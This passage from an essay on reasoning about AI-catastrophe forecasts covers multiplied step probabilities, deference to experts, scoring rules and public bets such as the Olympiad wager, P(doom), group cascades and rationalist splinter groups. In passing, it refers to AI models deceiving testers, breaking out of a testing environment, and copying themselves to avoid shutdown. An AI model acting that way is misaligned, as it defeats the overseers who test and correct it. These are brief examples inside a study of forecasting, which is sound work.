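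Kaufman has more reason than most to defend the method, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, that he could see no other likely route to revival, and that he had hoped for a high answer. He also points out that businesses routinely predict how many people will complete a process by estimating the share who get through each step, and do much better than if they guess the total. That is a good argument for the method in business, where a company can count how many customers drop out at each step, but nobody can count how many civilisations get through each of Carlsmith's steps.

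Carlsmith argues that some claims do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, a forecaster should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was an unusually good campaigner, a forecaster should ask about that directly.

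### Six safeguards against disaster

People who expect disaster can make the same mistake by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to survival. Soares defends his estimate that disaster is over 90% likely with a list of such steps. He argues that, among other things, somebody needs a workable plan for using the first powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, and a leading developer must accept the plan and have time to carry it out. Researchers must also foresee every lethal problem, and managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one.

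Suppose humanity needs six independent safeguards to hold, and each is 80% likely to do so. The chance that all six hold is 0.8^6, or 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of disaster. But someone could instead list six independent steps that are all required for disaster, and give each of those 80%. The chance of disaster would then be only 26%. With the same 80% estimates, disaster looks likely or unlikely depending on which outcome is assumed to need every step.

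The safeguards are probably not independent, because a world that is good at one is likely to be good at the others. For example, there might be a two-thirds chance that institutions are competent, in which case each safeguard has a 95% chance of holding, and a one-third chance that they are not, in which case each has a 50% chance. Each safeguard would still be 80% likely to hold overall, but the chance that all six hold would be about 50%, compared with 26% if they were independent. Soares accepts that the conditions are linked and that survival is therefore more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity has shown itself to be incompetent.

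Whether every safeguard is necessary matters even more. If any one of six independent safeguards were enough, all six would fail together less than once in 10,000 times. In Soares's illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that people would have some chance of surviving with only some of the three. For instance, a competent field might solve a hard problem, or a less competent one might solve an easy problem.

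The dialogue in *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* uses Yudkowsky's objection against his own side of the debate. A pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once AI becomes stronger than people, and that developers can't get them all right at the first attempt. The other speaker notes that 24 independent steps with a 95% chance each give only a 29% chance of success. To reach 90%, each step would need a chance of about 99.6%. One could argue in the same way that nobody will ever build a program that draws attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds and colours right all at once. Such programs exist because a system that learns to draw one thing well usually learns much of what it needs for the rest. One of the main disagreements between optimists and pessimists is whether safe behaviour carries over from one situation to another in this way.

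People can also exaggerate a risk by listing many ways it could happen, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Suppose AI could kill everyone in ten ways, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 1% chance. The total risk is 10%. Someone who estimates each at 5%, which still sounds cautious, will reach 50%.

Soares recommends writing out both what disaster requires and what survival requires, and reconciling the two. If Maya lists six steps to disaster and six to survival, and gives each step 80%, she gets 26% for each outcome. The two should add up to 100%, so 48% is unaccounted for. Some of it will belong to futures in which a step fails and the outcome happens anyway, and the rest will come from steps that she rated too low. The exercise will keep her from accepting whichever list she reads first, though it won't give her the right answer.

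### When to trust other people's judgement

So far Maya has been taking what forecasters call the inside view, predicting from the details of the case. To take the outside view, she would ignore most of the details and check how often similar cases had the predicted outcome. This helps someone new to a subject, who can't easily tell good details from bad ones.

Maya first has to decide which cases are similar. If she compares the warning with failed prophecies, she will start with a probability of a few per cent or less. If she compares AI with earlier inventions, she will find many accidents and no extinctions, but nobody would have survived to record an extinction. Some people prefer to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, because the fate of chimpanzees now depends largely on humans. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are more intelligent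 than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

Maya has so many comparisons available that she could choose one to suit almost any conclusion. The outside view is more useful if she tries several and becomes less certain if their results differ widely. Carlsmith uses it more loosely, as a source of doubt about his own argument. He suspects visions of the future as specific as his are usually wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. He also notes that most people he talks to about AI risk became his friends and colleagues because they were already worried.

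A more drastic response is to stop letting clever arguments change one's mind. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument, however unwelcome. Alexander defends people who refuse to accept a conclusion when they can't check the argument themselves.

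Bayes' rule partly supports him. Suppose Maya would find 90% of the true arguments about AI convincing, but also 80% of the false ones. Being convinced has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and should raise a credence of 10% to about 11%. Updating this little would protect her from a skilled advocate on either side, and she would have to be as unmoved by Ben's reassurances as by the book. But it would also leave her close to whatever she happened to believe before, and if everyone did the same, nobody could warn them of a new danger by explaining it. She could make an exception for claims she can check, such as whether a model broke out of a testing environment.

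Maya could instead defer to other people. Modest epistemology is the view that a person should mostly defer to others who know as much or more, even when their own reasoning leads to a different conclusion. If Maya disagrees with a hundred equally informed people, she is more likely to have made a mistake than all of them are. This is excellent advice on most medical questions, but on AI catastrophe she has to choose whom to defer to. If three experts tell her 1%, 10% and 90%, the average is 34% and the median is 10%. People who were already worried are more likely to study the danger, and people who weren't are more likely to work for companies like Ben's. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, none of these experts has had a chance to develop a tested skill at this kind of forecast.

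Yudkowsky argued against modest epistemology in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks people should ask whether a particular group of experts has the incentives and freedom to get a question right. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan. Although he had no training in economics, he sided with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money, and he saw Japan's later growth under a looser policy as support for their view. He argued that the bank's leaders gained little personally from making the right decision. He also objects that modest people can't explain why they defer to scientists and not to everyone who believes in ghosts without using their own judgement.

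This last objection is sound, since even choosing an expert takes judgement. But Maya would still need to know when her judgement is better than the experts', and people who are wrong about this often feel as sure as people who are right. Yudkowsky chose the Bank of Japan example himself, so it can't show how often amateurs who overrule experts are right. He also has an interest in the answer, because most people would have to overrule many experts to accept his forecast. If Maya asks about incentives, as he advises, she will find reasons to distrust both AI companies and the authors and charities who have built careers on warning about them.

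*In defence of epistemic modesty* suggests keeping two estimates. Maya might reach 59% from her own reading of the argument, then lower it to 30% to allow for the people who disagree with her. She should act on the 30%, but when others ask for her opinion, it is usually more helpful to tell them the 59%. If everyone reported only the adjusted estimate, people would count the same opinions several times and could drift into agreement without new evidence.

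### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Maya may also hear that she should act on the warning even if it is almost certainly wrong, because so much is at stake. This resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes it worth betting on God. A stranger demands $10 from her and threatens to kill 10^20 people by magic if she refuses. Maya thinks the chance that he can do this is at most one in 10^15. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected loss of 100,000 lives, so it seems that she should pay. If she lowers the probability, he can threaten more people.

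Allowing for hidden mistakes makes the puzzle harder, because Maya can't dismiss the threat by arguing that it is impossible when her argument has some chance of being wrong. She can say that the stranger might be just as likely to kill people because she paid him, or that a claim about more victims deserves a lower probability. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take a warning seriously. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. One objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster. The paper replies that this objection does not fit AI, where the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

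The reply is right about people who put the risk at 10% or more. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, without considering trillions of future people. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive today is an expected loss of about 800 million lives. Someone who thinks 10% is far too high should say what is wrong with the estimate, because calling the argument a Pascal's mugging assumes that the probability is tiny. Carlsmith thinks delaying superintelligence by at least a few years, to learn how to make it safe, would probably be worthwhile even for someone who cared only about people alive now.

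The puzzle can return when one person decides what to do. Suppose Maya puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but thinks a donation from her has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it. Counting the 8 billion people alive today, she could expect to save less than a hundredth of a life. If she also counts 10^20 people who might live in the future, the same donation seems to save 100 million lives. Her decision then depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a number nobody can check, even though the catastrophe is not improbable.

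## Bets, published probabilities and scores

People lose nothing by being wrong about a probability they keep to themselves. Members of LessWrong try to change that by betting on their forecasts and publishing their probabilities for others to score.

### Why the community asks for bets

When someone gives an AI a 16% chance of winning gold at a named contest by a named date, everyone can tell which results would count for or against the forecaster, and by how much. A vaguer forecast, such as that AI will soon transform mathematics, lets the forecaster claim to have been right after almost any outcome.

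LessWrong's wiki entry *Betting* says that a person should usually accept a bet that looks profitable given their beliefs, or else change those beliefs until it no longer does. In *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, the economist Tabarrok (2012) wanted the New York Times to make Nate Silver and other pundits bet on their forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* explains that the tax takes money from people who turn out to be wrong and also makes people who expect to pay it think more carefully before they speak.

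A stake could also help against motivated reasoning. A person about to risk $1,000 wants to keep the money as well as be right, so they have more reason to look for what they have missed.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas in general. Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often, replied that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when given constructive criticism. A writer on the economics site Econlib objects that people turn down bets for many reasons besides fear of losing. Even accepted bets can reveal nothing about a bettor's beliefs. Marginal Revolution describes a bettor called Noah who had arranged his bets so that he couldn't lose.

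### Scores that favour honesty

A bet needs two people who disagree, but a scoring rule can be applied to one person's forecasts. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave rain a 70% chance scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.7², or 0.49, if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened. In base 2, it is measured in bits, and the same forecaster loses 0.51 bits if it rains and 1.74 bits if it doesn't.

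Under both rules, people can expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Write q for the probability a person believes and p for the one they state. Their expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

They can't change the last term by stating a different number, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Their expected logarithmic score is:

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

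The slope of this expression is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it. The score therefore peaks when p equals q.

Some rules that look just as sensible encourage people to exaggerate. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely would then do best by claiming to be certain:

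| Stated chance of rain | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss (bits) | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

Under the logarithmic score, forecasters who call an event impossible take an infinite loss if it happens. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this pushes unsure forecasters toward the high end of their range when they estimate the risk of a rare disaster. But they accept in a note that the best forecast is the average of the range. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should say about 1%.

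Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about track records. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

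Those enormous figures depend on the choice of questions. Suppose both forecasters answered the same 300 questions about unrelated one-in-a-million events, and none of the events happened. The results would favour the first forecaster by about 20 to 1. So a test with enough questions about small risks can expose someone who exaggerates them. It still wouldn't show that the better forecaster had any skill at predicting extinction.

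### The Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano recorded their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would reach the gold standard, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The winner would get credit for being right, but no money.

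Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure if he wanted more credit for a win. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated his forecast as exactly 16%. Christiano's own forecast was 8%. Under the logarithmic score, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or 1 bit, on Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, on Yudkowsky if none did.

The unequal stakes were fair to both, since each could expect to gain if his own probability was right. Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano about 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits by winning but lost 0.9 by losing.

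In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano conceded.

| | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score after the gold medals | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Brier score if no AI had won gold | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Logarithmic loss after the gold medals | 3.64 bits | 2.64 bits |
| Logarithmic loss if no AI had won gold | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits |

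Yudkowsky did better, but both men scored badly because they had thought the event unlikely. An uninformed guess of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25.

One bit means the result was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's. An observer who had trusted them equally could now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight. Christiano first suggested this update, then moved it to a footnote after a commenter called it far too strong and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Neither man had studied the question for long, so the result tested their quick guesses more than their ways of thinking about AI.

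The choice of factor matters a lot if the observer applies it to forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose they trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of disaster at 90% and the other at 10%, for an average of 50%. Doubling the first forecaster's weight raises the average to 63%, but multiplying it by 1.05 raises the average only to 51%. The smaller change seems much more reasonable in response to a result about school mathematics. Christiano described the bet as a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and wrote that he and Yudkowsky had failed to find a clean disagreement on the deeper questions.

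He said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in what AI can do, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Because he had stated these large changes beforehand, he could not easily shrink them after losing.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals themselves revealed little about progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems from 5 to 25 and the unsolved one at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem he rated 30 that May, and another Google system had solved one he rated 40 in 2024. A problem rated between 25 and 50 could have shown whether the new models were better, but the 2025 contest had none. Epoch AI does credit the new models with reliability, because they had a single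 attempt and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, because Epoch AI compared the medals with what people knew by mid-2025, more than three years after the two men made their forecasts. Most of the surprise had already come in smaller steps by then. The difficulty ratings do show how much the bet depended on luck, since the models might have missed gold if one of the easy problems had been hard.

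### Betting on the end of the world

Nobody could collect on an ordinary bet that everyone will die, so Caplan, the doubter, paid Yudkowsky $100 up front (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with goals of its own has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface then.

Yudkowsky said in a comment that the bet's terms were not necessarily a strong statement of his beliefs, although they seem to imply that disaster is at least 50% likely, since he must repay double. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to keep the world going.

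Interest rates make the terms even less revealing. Money doubles in 13 years at 5.5% a year, so Caplan regards the bet as mainly a prediction that interest rates, after inflation, will stay below that. If he had instead saved his $100 at 2%, it would have grown to about $129 by 2030, compared with $200 from Yudkowsky. Extinction would make his savings as worthless as Yudkowsky's debt, so the bet beats saving whether Caplan thinks extinction is 1% or 60% likely.

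The same applies to the pessimist. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% should prefer that to borrowing from Caplan at 5.5%. Their credence in disaster affects whether they should borrow at all, but not which lender they should choose.

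The doubter also has to trust the pessimist to pay. If Caplan could earn 2% elsewhere, he needs about a 65% chance of repayment in a world that survives. Vasco Grilo did a similar calculation in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo assumed that shares would earn 5% a year, and worked out that he would come out ahead if he got back at least 60% of what Colbourn owed.

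Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million per year. Colbourn thought human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. The same terms suited both, so an outsider could not work out either man's probability from the bet.

Collateral would solve the problem of trust, but it would remove the pessimist's reason to bet. Someone who receives €10,000 but has to lock up €20,000 has less to spend before the expected disaster than they started with. Commenters told Colbourn that he could do better with a bank loan. He answered that he couldn't get one without a stable income, and that he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. One commenter replied that bets made for publicity are worse evidence of what people believe.

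Colbourn has since accepted a smaller bet with Caplan, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026). Colbourn received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030, which is like borrowing at about 19% a year or more. Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is almost certain of disaster by 2030, but someone who puts the chance at 20% should expect an 80% chance of having to live with the debt.

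### Proxy questions

People can't usefully bet on extinction, but they can bet on something that they think is connected to it and would happen earlier. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. The 4-to-1 odds imply a probability of 20%. Nobody pays until the bet is settled, so interest distorts these odds much less than those of Caplan's bets. The bettors set no money aside and rely on each other's reputations.

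They measure growth from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't qualify, and they count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

A proxy may not track the belief that people care about. An economy could grow by 15% before either a disaster or a golden age. Caplan describes a similar bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically, but hasn't decided whether for better or worse.

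A proxy can also test a different disagreement from the one intended. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky said it was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own that the world economy would double within four years at some point before the end of the world. So slow growth would not count against Yudkowsky's forecast in the way a sceptic might expect.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a search for better proxies. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical worried and unworried pair from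 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities did not seem to be strong proxies.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that it would be surprising if one question could settle a disagreement this large, because the two sides would then already disagree less. The 5% is also an average over the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change someone's mind a lot.

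Defenders of proxies can reply that people should use many of them and say beforehand how each result would affect their main belief, as Christiano did with transformative AI. Ten independent results that each favoured one forecaster by a factor of 1.1 would together favour that forecaster by a factor of about 2.6. This answers the objection only partly, because forecasters who choose the link between the proxy and catastrophe can make it so weak that no result will ever matter, though other people can see this.

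### Putting a number on doom

Many people skip the proxies and publish a probability for the disaster itself. This number, called P(doom), is a person's credence that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People differ on which outcomes count and by what date, so two people who both say 10% may be predicting different things.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a suitable record nor a tested theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would describe current systems, not the future ones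 that people fear.

A stated p(doom) is a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes it sound like a measurement. Officials then turn the number back into a vague feeling. For example, Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts.

Khan's case also shows why numbers are useful. If she had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have noticed that she accepted a chance of catastrophe close to one in six. People who avoid numbers still have to judge how likely things are. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about which policies would raise it.

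This is a good reason to state numbers in an argument, but it doesn't make any particular number trustworthy. A single figure also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone who has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, might give a star a probability of 1/3, its share of the sides they have seen. But the evidence supports a star only to a degree of 1/6, because they know of just one star among the six sides. A star is plausible to a degree of 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars.

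A p(doom) of 25% could come from someone who thinks they have nearly all the relevant evidence and finds that a quarter of it points to disaster, or from someone who thinks they have less than 1% of the evidence. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

The extra questions would make ignorance easier to see, but the answers would still be guesses, as Lohn admits. Combining the answers can also give very different results, depending on how the experts treat their remaining uncertainty. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they don't know about the rest, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32%. If they assign the rest to safety, one standard rule gives about 4%.

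Someone offered MacAskill's side of the growth bet would still need a single number, because they have to decide whether fast growth is more or less than 20% likely. They could also say what would change that number. A forecaster who says 25% and expects next year's safety tests to move them to either 10% or 40% tells people much more than one who only says 25%.

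## Rules of discussion and errors that a group shares

When people publish their probabilities, others read them and adjust their own. Members of a forum who learn from each other this way can all become very confident without anyone finding out anything new.

### How agreement can feed on itself

Suppose three friends each give AI catastrophe a 20% chance. They all read the same report about a model that deceived its testers, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 2, so each moves to 33%. When they meet, each hears that the other two have doubled their odds, and mistakes this for two more pieces of evidence, each as strong as the report. At a second meeting, each hears that the others' odds have risen fourfold since the first, and again mistakes the increases for new evidence.

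| Stage | Odds of catastrophe | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1:4 | 20% |
| After the report | 1:2 | 33% |
| After the first meeting | 2:1 | 67% |
| After the second meeting | 32:1 | 97% |

The evidence still justifies only 33%. Three unrelated reports of the same strength would have justified 67%, but even then a second meeting should not have moved the friends any further. *A potential problem with group epistemics* works through a similar case and attributes the mistake to people using each other's beliefs without allowing for the evidence they share. In Herd's rough table, the bias that people pick up from others was applied only once, whereas this error grows every time the friends talk.

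This is a form of information cascade, in which people rely so heavily on each other's opinions that those opinions stop adding information. Economists usually use the term for a case in which everyone reasons correctly. For example, people in a queue each have a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time, and they announce their guesses in turn. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own clue says no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone behind her is in the same position, so a hundred people saying yes provide no more evidence than the first two. One time in nine, the first two clues are both wrong and the whole queue follows them, although pooling a hundred clues would almost always give the right answer.

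In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. The students worked in groups of 12 and guessed five times on each question. Between guesses they were given the group's average, every member's guess, or no information about the others. When they learned about the others' guesses, their own drew closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

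Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 120 and 150, for an average of 110. After talking, they guess 100, 110 and 120. The average is still 110, but the range has shrunk from 90 to 20, so an observer could think the answer is much better established than it is.

The three people are also closer to the truth than before. The psychologist Simon Farrell made the same point about the students in a reply to the study. A newcomer to LessWrong may therefore improve a wild guess about AI by moving it toward what others think, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting agreement as further evidence. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards, as the students could have done with their guesses about the border.

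### What the forum's rules are meant to prevent

One remedy is to keep two estimates, as *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggested, one that takes other people's opinions into account and one that doesn't, and to share the second. In the example, each friend would say that the report had doubled their odds and that they had no other source. They would then notice that they had all read the same report. Keeping the estimates separate gets harder with time, because someone who has spent ten years on the forum learned many of their "own" arguments there and may no longer remember which ones they checked.

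Many authors on LessWrong begin a post with a note on its "epistemic status". An author might write that they spent an afternoon on the idea, have no training in the subject and would not be surprised to be wrong. Readers tend to take fluent writing as a sign of confidence, and the note is supposed to stop a passing thought from spreading as a considered view. But the note takes almost no effort to write, and nobody scores it. An author can label an alarming claim speculative and still frighten readers who later remember the claim but forget the label.

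Since 2022, members have also been able to vote separately on a comment's quality, which affects how prominently it appears, and on whether they agree with it. A well-argued case that AI is safe might score +40 for quality and −25 for agreement. Without the agreement vote, people who disliked a conclusion could push a good argument out of sight, and later readers would see mostly one side.

People don't always separate their votes on a comment's quality from their votes on whether they agree with it. In the discussion under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, an announcement from March 2026, one member objected that others had lowered a critic's quality score when they could have just disagreed with her. Separate votes also don't prevent a cascade if voters look at the totals first.

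The Center for Applied Rationality taught a technique called double crux at its workshops. It is for two people who keep arguing about points that wouldn't change either person's mind. Each looks for a crux, a claim that would change their view of the main question if they changed their mind about it. If the same claim is a crux for both and they disagree about it, they drop the original argument and look for ways to check that claim.

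Ana, the invented researcher who expects disaster, and Ben, the invented head of research who doesn't, might settle on whether good behaviour that developers train into a model will last once the model is powerful enough to take over. Suppose they hold these views:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that good behaviour lasts | 20% | 95% |
| Credence in disaster if it does | 20% | 2% |
| Credence in disaster if it doesn't | 95% | 40% |
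| Credence in disaster now | 80% | 4% |

They are 76 percentage points apart. The gap would shrink to 18 points if they learned that good behaviour lasts, and to 55 if they learned that it doesn't. So they would do better to discuss whether good behaviour lasts than to discuss killer robots in films.

A crux this good may be hard to find. The participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project expected even one of their best questions to narrow their disagreement only slightly. Someone whose opinion rests on twenty weak reasons has no single crux to offer. People can also name a crux sincerely and then fail to change their minds when it goes against them, so it helps to write down the numbers beforehand.

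### When doubters leave

All these rules work only if someone in the discussion disagrees. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift toward cultish behaviour unless its members keep working against it, just as a house heats up in summer when the air conditioning is turned off. Ordinary loyalty to their own side is enough to cause the drift. A good cause does not prevent it, and he thinks this also applies to a group devoted to rationality.

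*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, which Yudkowsky wrote the same month, describes one way it can happen. A hot liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape, because the ones left behind are slower on average. Similarly, when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder, the members with the most doubts are the most likely to leave, and the others lose their restraining influence.

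Suppose six members put the chance of disaster at 10%, 30%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, for an average of 50%. If the two most sceptical members leave, the average rises to 65% although nobody has changed their mind. The member at 50%, who was at the group's average, is now its most sceptical member. If the remaining members then move toward each other's estimates, that member's estimate will rise without any new evidence.

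Yudkowsky advises groups to tolerate dissenters well past the point where throwing them out seems justified. He wasn't the first to describe the mechanism. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credits Russell Hardin, who proposed it in a book arguing that much apparently irrational behaviour is rational.

The essay opens with the claim that cults often come back stronger after a major shock. Kelly's work on failed prophecies has since made that doubtful, but the essay's arithmetic doesn't depend on it, since a group can shrink, become more extreme and then collapse.

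To find out whether this has happened on LessWrong, someone would have to compare the past credences of members who left with those of members who stayed, and no such comparison seems to exist. The fall in activity before 2015 doesn't settle the question, because people leave forums for many reasons. Christiano, who is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, was still arguing with him and recording bets on the forum years after it began, which is some evidence against a strong version of the effect.

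Selection can also happen as people join a group. Suppose 1,000 people read a short introduction to AI risk, and half are convinced enough to read something longer. Half of those find the longer text convincing and go on to read a book, which convinces half of them. The remaining 125 are among those who know the arguments best, and they all agree. Of the other 875, 750 never opened the book, so they can't rebut it. If a mistaken argument can also convince half its readers at each stage, unanimity among the 125 is very weak evidence that they are right.

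AI companies can also lose their doubters, who in their case are the most worried employees. When Leike left OpenAI and Coxon left Anthropic, the remaining staff were, on average, slightly less alarmed than the staff had been before. Ben should therefore be as careful about trusting his colleagues' calm as Ana is about trusting her friends' worry.

### Small groups that went wrong

The best-known failures came from small groups on the edge of the community. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, along with others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend, so the article draws on unusual access but is not very independent of its subject.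 Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which apparently did no harm.

Leverage Research, an independent organisation that probably never had more than a few dozen staff at once, tried to build a complete theory of the mind. Its Connection Theory was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of each other's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which they firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. According to Brennan, someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they had only been irritated that day.

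The method produced its own confirmation, because a person who acts on a chart of their mind will start to resemble the chart, and nobody else can check what they believed beforehand. When researchers noticed that the theory was incomplete, some turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Over time many came to treat the occult as a real and powerful force, and eventually rival factions fought each other with rituals. Some groups had to work around a member's belief in magic even when deciding who would fetch the groceries.

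A claim that hidden influences are affecting a colleague's mind has the same fault as Yudkowsky's "floating" beliefs, because it rules out almost nothing the colleague might do. Members of Leverage were well placed to know this. But research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the ones that had stayed fairly normal could not see what the others were doing or object to it. Anyone who said the theory was wrong also risked losing their home, relationships and support, because the staff lived together, mostly dated each other, and relied on Leverage for meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis.

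The group that outsiders call the Zizians, a name the people involved don't use, is smaller still. The name comes from Ziz LaSota, whom authorities describe as the group's leader. Investigators have linked the group to six violent deaths between 2022 and 2025. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and that none had been tried.

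The cases have moved slowly since then:

- In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June with murdering her parents, as Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, reported.
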